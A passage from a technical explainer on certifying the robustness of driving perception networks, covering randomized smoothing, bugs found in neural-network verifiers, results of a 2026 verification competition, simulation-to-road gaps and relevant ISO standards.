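The method also does not protect against deliberate changes. At a threshold of 0.5, its lower bound on IoU differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average from the IoU that a standard attack reached. Much of this gap probably arises because the attacks found images that random noise would almost never produce. Brückner and colleagues call the certificates unsound for this reason. Their criticism is correct if a certificate is supposed to exclude every counterexample, but Liu and colleagues claim only a probability under a stated distribution and say that their method gives no deterministic guarantee.

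### Smoothed and Lipschitz-constrained detectors

Randomized smoothing gives large detectors a guarantee that covers deliberate changes to the image, but it alters the detector. *Detection as Regression* (2020) applies it to YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, using a wrapper that runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and outputs the median of each box coordinate.

The guarantee comes from the noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let r be the largest permitted change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. For any such change, the new median lies between two percentiles of the coordinate's values on noisy copies of the original image:

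Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If they put a car's left edge at pixels 96 and 104, the median edge stays between those pixels for every permitted image. The same calculation for the other edges gives four ranges, from which the exact IoU method can compute the worst overlap.

Apart from a small chance that the percentiles were misestimated from the samples, this guarantee holds for every image within r, including any that an attacker chooses. However, it applies only to the wrapped detector, not the original one. The wrapped detector is also slower because it processes many copies of each frame, and noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts colour values by 64 steps, which can hide distant objects.

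The study demonstrated its certificates for r below 0.36. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this limit allows a single value to change by 91 steps. Changing every value in a 640 × 640 colour image by one step gives r = 4.3, about twelve times the limit. The smoothing certificate therefore covers strong changes to a few pixels but not the slight change to all pixels that Liu and colleagues sampled.

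*DetectorGuard* certifies protection against another threat, a patch in the image that hides an object. It adds a provably robust image classifier to an ordinary detector. The classifier has limited accuracy by itself, but the combined system keeps nearly all of the detector's accuracy on unaltered images.

Another option is to limit how fast a detector's outputs can change as its input changes. *LipSSD* (2026) builds an SSD detector with Lipschitz-constrained components and tests whether it withstands attacks better. It reports only empirical robustness, without certification, so a stronger attack might still succeed. For comparison, it cites a modified YOLOv2 that Nirala and Sarkar trained with interval bounds and certified on 128 × 128 pixel images of runways.

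A Lipschitz constant could support a certificate for a detector, as it does for a classifier. The proof would have to bound how much the final boxes can change after the detector converts offsets into boxes and filters them with the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS). Even a tiny change in confidence can cause either filter to delete a whole box.

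## Judging what a verification result shows about road safety

A developer who calls a driving classifier "verified" may have proved something about every picture in a set, or may only have searched for errors and found none. A reviewer can find out what the word means by asking:

1. Which network did the developer check? The answer should identify the exact file of weights, the number format and the steps that prepare each camera image.
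2. Which inputs does the result cover, how did the developer choose them, and which pictures did they leave out?
3. Which property did they check? An unchanged label is weaker than a correct one, and a correct box before non-maximum suppression is weaker than a correct box after it.
4. Is the result a proof, a statistical guarantee or a search?
5. How many cases ended without an answer, and does the headline percentage count them?

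### An invented claim

In this invented example, a company announces that its "car"/"no car" classifier is "96% verified against image disturbances". According to its test report, engineers collected 1,150 daytime photographs of cars and removed the 150 that the classifier got wrong. For each of the other 1,000, they used a verifier to try to prove that the answer stays "car" when every colour value changes by up to one step. The verifier completed 480 proofs, found 20 counterexamples and ran out of time on the other 500.

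The 96% is 480 divided by 500, so it leaves out every timeout. With the timeouts included, the company has proved the property for 48% of the 1,000 photographs. The share that actually has the property could be anywhere from 48% to 98%. The proofs cover 42% of the original 1,150 photographs. Another 13% can't have the property because the network gets them wrong.

The vehicle brakes by radar within 30 metres and needs the camera beyond that. Only 200 of the 1,000 photographs show a car 30 to 60 metres away, and the verifier completed proofs for 30 of them. The company has therefore proved the property for 15% of the photographs that show a car at a distance where the classifier matters. According to the report, the engineers analysed the network with 32-bit numbers, but the vehicle runs a compressed 8-bit version, so strictly none of the proofs applies to the network in the vehicle.

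### How a verifier can be wrong

A program that implements a sound verification method can still contain a bug. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for such bugs by planting counterexamples in networks during training. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. For each counterexample, the researchers chose a random change close to the permitted limit and trained the network to misclassify the changed input by a small margin. They also trained it to answer correctly on the changed inputs that an automatic attack kept finding. They kept only the counterexamples that much stronger attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

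α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling. In one network with nine hidden counterexamples, each tool reported nine false proofs when it split the problem by neurons. When they split by inputs instead, α,β-CROWN reported six and NeuralSAT three. Both tools compute bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width. When a network's window moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds and gave no warning.

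Both tools used the library, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The developers have since fixed the bug, but anyone who switches to average pooling because it makes proofs easier should check that their verifier includes the fix.

The 2023 version of another tool, Marabou, reported false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in one network and for 19 of 20 in two small vision transformers. The cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers. The networks' inputs had at most 75 numbers, so this test would have missed a bug that appears only in large networks.

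*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes bugs in an earlier program that certifies individual answers using Lipschitz constants. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which hardly changes how sensitive the network is to its input. The program then computed constants that were far too small. It reported 98.42% of 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the digits it had certified. A separate bug made the program certify any output in which all scores were equal, even though the slightest change can break such a tie.

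Floating-point arithmetic can make a proof wrong even when the code has no ordinary bug. Computers usually store a network's numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different scores.

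A proof that the "car" score is highest by at least 0.00001 means little if rounding can shift the scores by 0.0001. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by allowing for rounding in the network itself. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Tobler and colleagues examined a program in which rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights into zero. A constant of zero would mean that no change to the image could change the network's answer.

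**A mismatch between the analysed and the deployed network** can be much larger than a rounding error. Suppose a developer compresses a network by rounding its weights to the nearest 0.01. Each weight can change by up to 0.005, so the output of a kernel with 27 weights and inputs between 0 and 1 can change by up to 0.135, and later layers can amplify the change. Verifying the compressed network itself, and repeating the proof after any retraining, avoids this mismatch. The analysis should also use the deployed system's method for shrinking camera frames, since a different method gives the network a different picture.

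The software around the network can also fail. Around 2020, Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder on YOLO's source code. They found memory errors that could cause the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. In a webcam demonstration, two parts of the program could access the same image at once, which could corrupt it and cause missed objects. A proof about the network's arithmetic doesn't cover either fault, but ordinary software analysis can find both.

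### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools in the main track of the 2026 verification competition. The other five, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
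| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The first column combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The difference matters for safety because a false proof hides an error, while an invalid counterexample raises a false alarm that anyone can check by running the network. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and the tool received credit for none of them. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result was probably also a rejected counterexample. No tool settled that case, so a claimed proof would have gone unrefuted and counted as correct.

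Because of that rule, the table may also understate the number of false proofs. For most benchmarks, the organisers don't know the right answers in advance, so a reported proof earns full points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A high rank is also weak evidence of soundness, because a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero. NeuralSAT came fourth despite 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on a single sentence-classification benchmark.

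The organisers of the 2026 competition checked counterexamples more strictly. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, to allow for rounding. This could make a true property look false, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the range, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software.

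A counterexample counted if its output broke the property exactly or came within 0.0001 of doing so, and the tool got full points in both cases, but only an exact violation could refute another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore earn points for contradictory answers to the same question. The organisers' own run uses rounded arithmetic, so cases very close to the border remain undecided in principle.

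Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, and its maker knows that exactly half of the properties are true. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. All 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect results came from this benchmark.

The other benchmark, based on Zhou and colleagues' idea, contains hidden counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that every property in the 2025 version was false, so a tool could avoid all penalties by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version had 60 properties, and five tools each received credit for proving 14 of them. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13. NeuralSAT gave incorrect results on eight properties for which other tools had found valid counterexamples.

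A clean record on such tests is useful to a reviewer only if the tested version and layer types match those in the claim. Reviewers can also run the network on thousands of permitted images, which takes little compute, and check that every neuron's value stays within the verifier's bounds. A value outside them reveals an error, but finding none doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

### Proofs that a second program can check

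A verifier can also output its proof so that a simpler program can check it. For the earlier network with one pixel and two neurons, the checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range of x and that each bound follows from the network's weights. It can do this without information about how the verifier chose the split or adjusted the slopes. It can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own arithmetic.

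The record grows with the number of cases, which may reach millions for an image network. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. The competition does not yet require such records, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

The checker may contain bugs too, so Tobler and colleagues proved the correctness of a program that certifies individual answers. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets its written specification. For each pair of labels, the program computes a Lipschitz constant for the difference between their scores. It then certifies an answer if the winning score's lead is too large for the permitted image change to close.

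The earlier program estimated its Lipschitz constants with a method that can underestimate them. Tobler and colleagues use a slower method that always gives a valid upper bound, and they compute with exact fractions. Their proof covers their own program's code, which rules out both bugs they had found in the earlier one. However, the proof applies only to fully connected ReLU networks, not to the convolutional networks used in automated driving. It also leaves out some floating-point problems.

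Neither approach helps if the property is the wrong one, such as an unchanged label where the original label was already wrong.

### From simulated pictures to real roads

A result about generated pictures applies to the road only if the network responds to real pictures in the same way. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues tested this for a whole vehicle. They used Scenic and VerifAI to find safe and unsafe simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, then repeated some of them on a test track in California. The track result matched the simulation in 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe.

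Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests, but more than a third of the failures it predicted did not happen on the track. The few track failures in tests that simulation had predicted would be safe matter more, because a developer who relied on simulation alone would have missed them. There were few track tests, and they covered braking and steering as well as perception, so these percentages don't show how often a camera classifier's errors in simulation also happen on the track.

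Newer studies give only partial evidence on that point. The 2026 SimFusion study needed a trained model to predict when two simulators would agree, so a failure may not carry over even from one simulator to another. For ReactBench-AD, also from 2026, Theodoridis and colleagues checked that a detector could recognise their rendered objects but did not photograph real objects in the same positions for comparison. The method for estimating camera poses from a known road-vehicle sign passed its test on real images, but only at distances of up to 1.5 metres.

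Accuracy on real photographs from one place doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. The competition's first traffic-sign network did much worse on Chinese signs than on German ones. It also did worse on Belgian signs, with an accuracy of 88.2%.

For a road classifier, testers could measure the gap between generated and real pictures by photographing a parked car at 50 measured positions and generating a matching picture for each, with the same position, background and lighting. They would then compare the network's answers pair by pair, because the network may be equally accurate on both sets but make its errors at different positions. If the positions are a random sample and all 50 pairs agree, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the answers differ at less than 6% of such positions.

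### Standards and regulation

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. A classifier that misses a dark car in the middle of the road is a typical case, since the camera, chip and code may all work as designed. Developers who follow the standard identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from undiscovered scenarios. An error map or a search for collisions can supply part of this evidence, and the standard does not require a mathematical proof about the network.

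ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more specifically. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends the safety work to choosing training data, testing the trained model, making the safety argument and monitoring after release. Several of the reviewer's questions belong in the safety argument, especially which version of the model the developers tested and whether their data match the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

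ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard that deals directly with formal methods. It describes how to choose and apply them to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. One property it covers is stability, meaning that the network's output stays the same across a stated set of inputs. Following the standard would make a robustness claim easier to review, but would not settle Khlaaf and Ryan's doubts about robustness around individual images.

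These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. No regulator appears to require formal verification of a perception network. The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles rely on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, documentation and tests, and they allow simulation that the manufacturer shows to be credible. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't require formal verification. A manufacturer can therefore choose whether to use formal proofs, and must show the assessor how each one supports the claim that the vehicle is safe.
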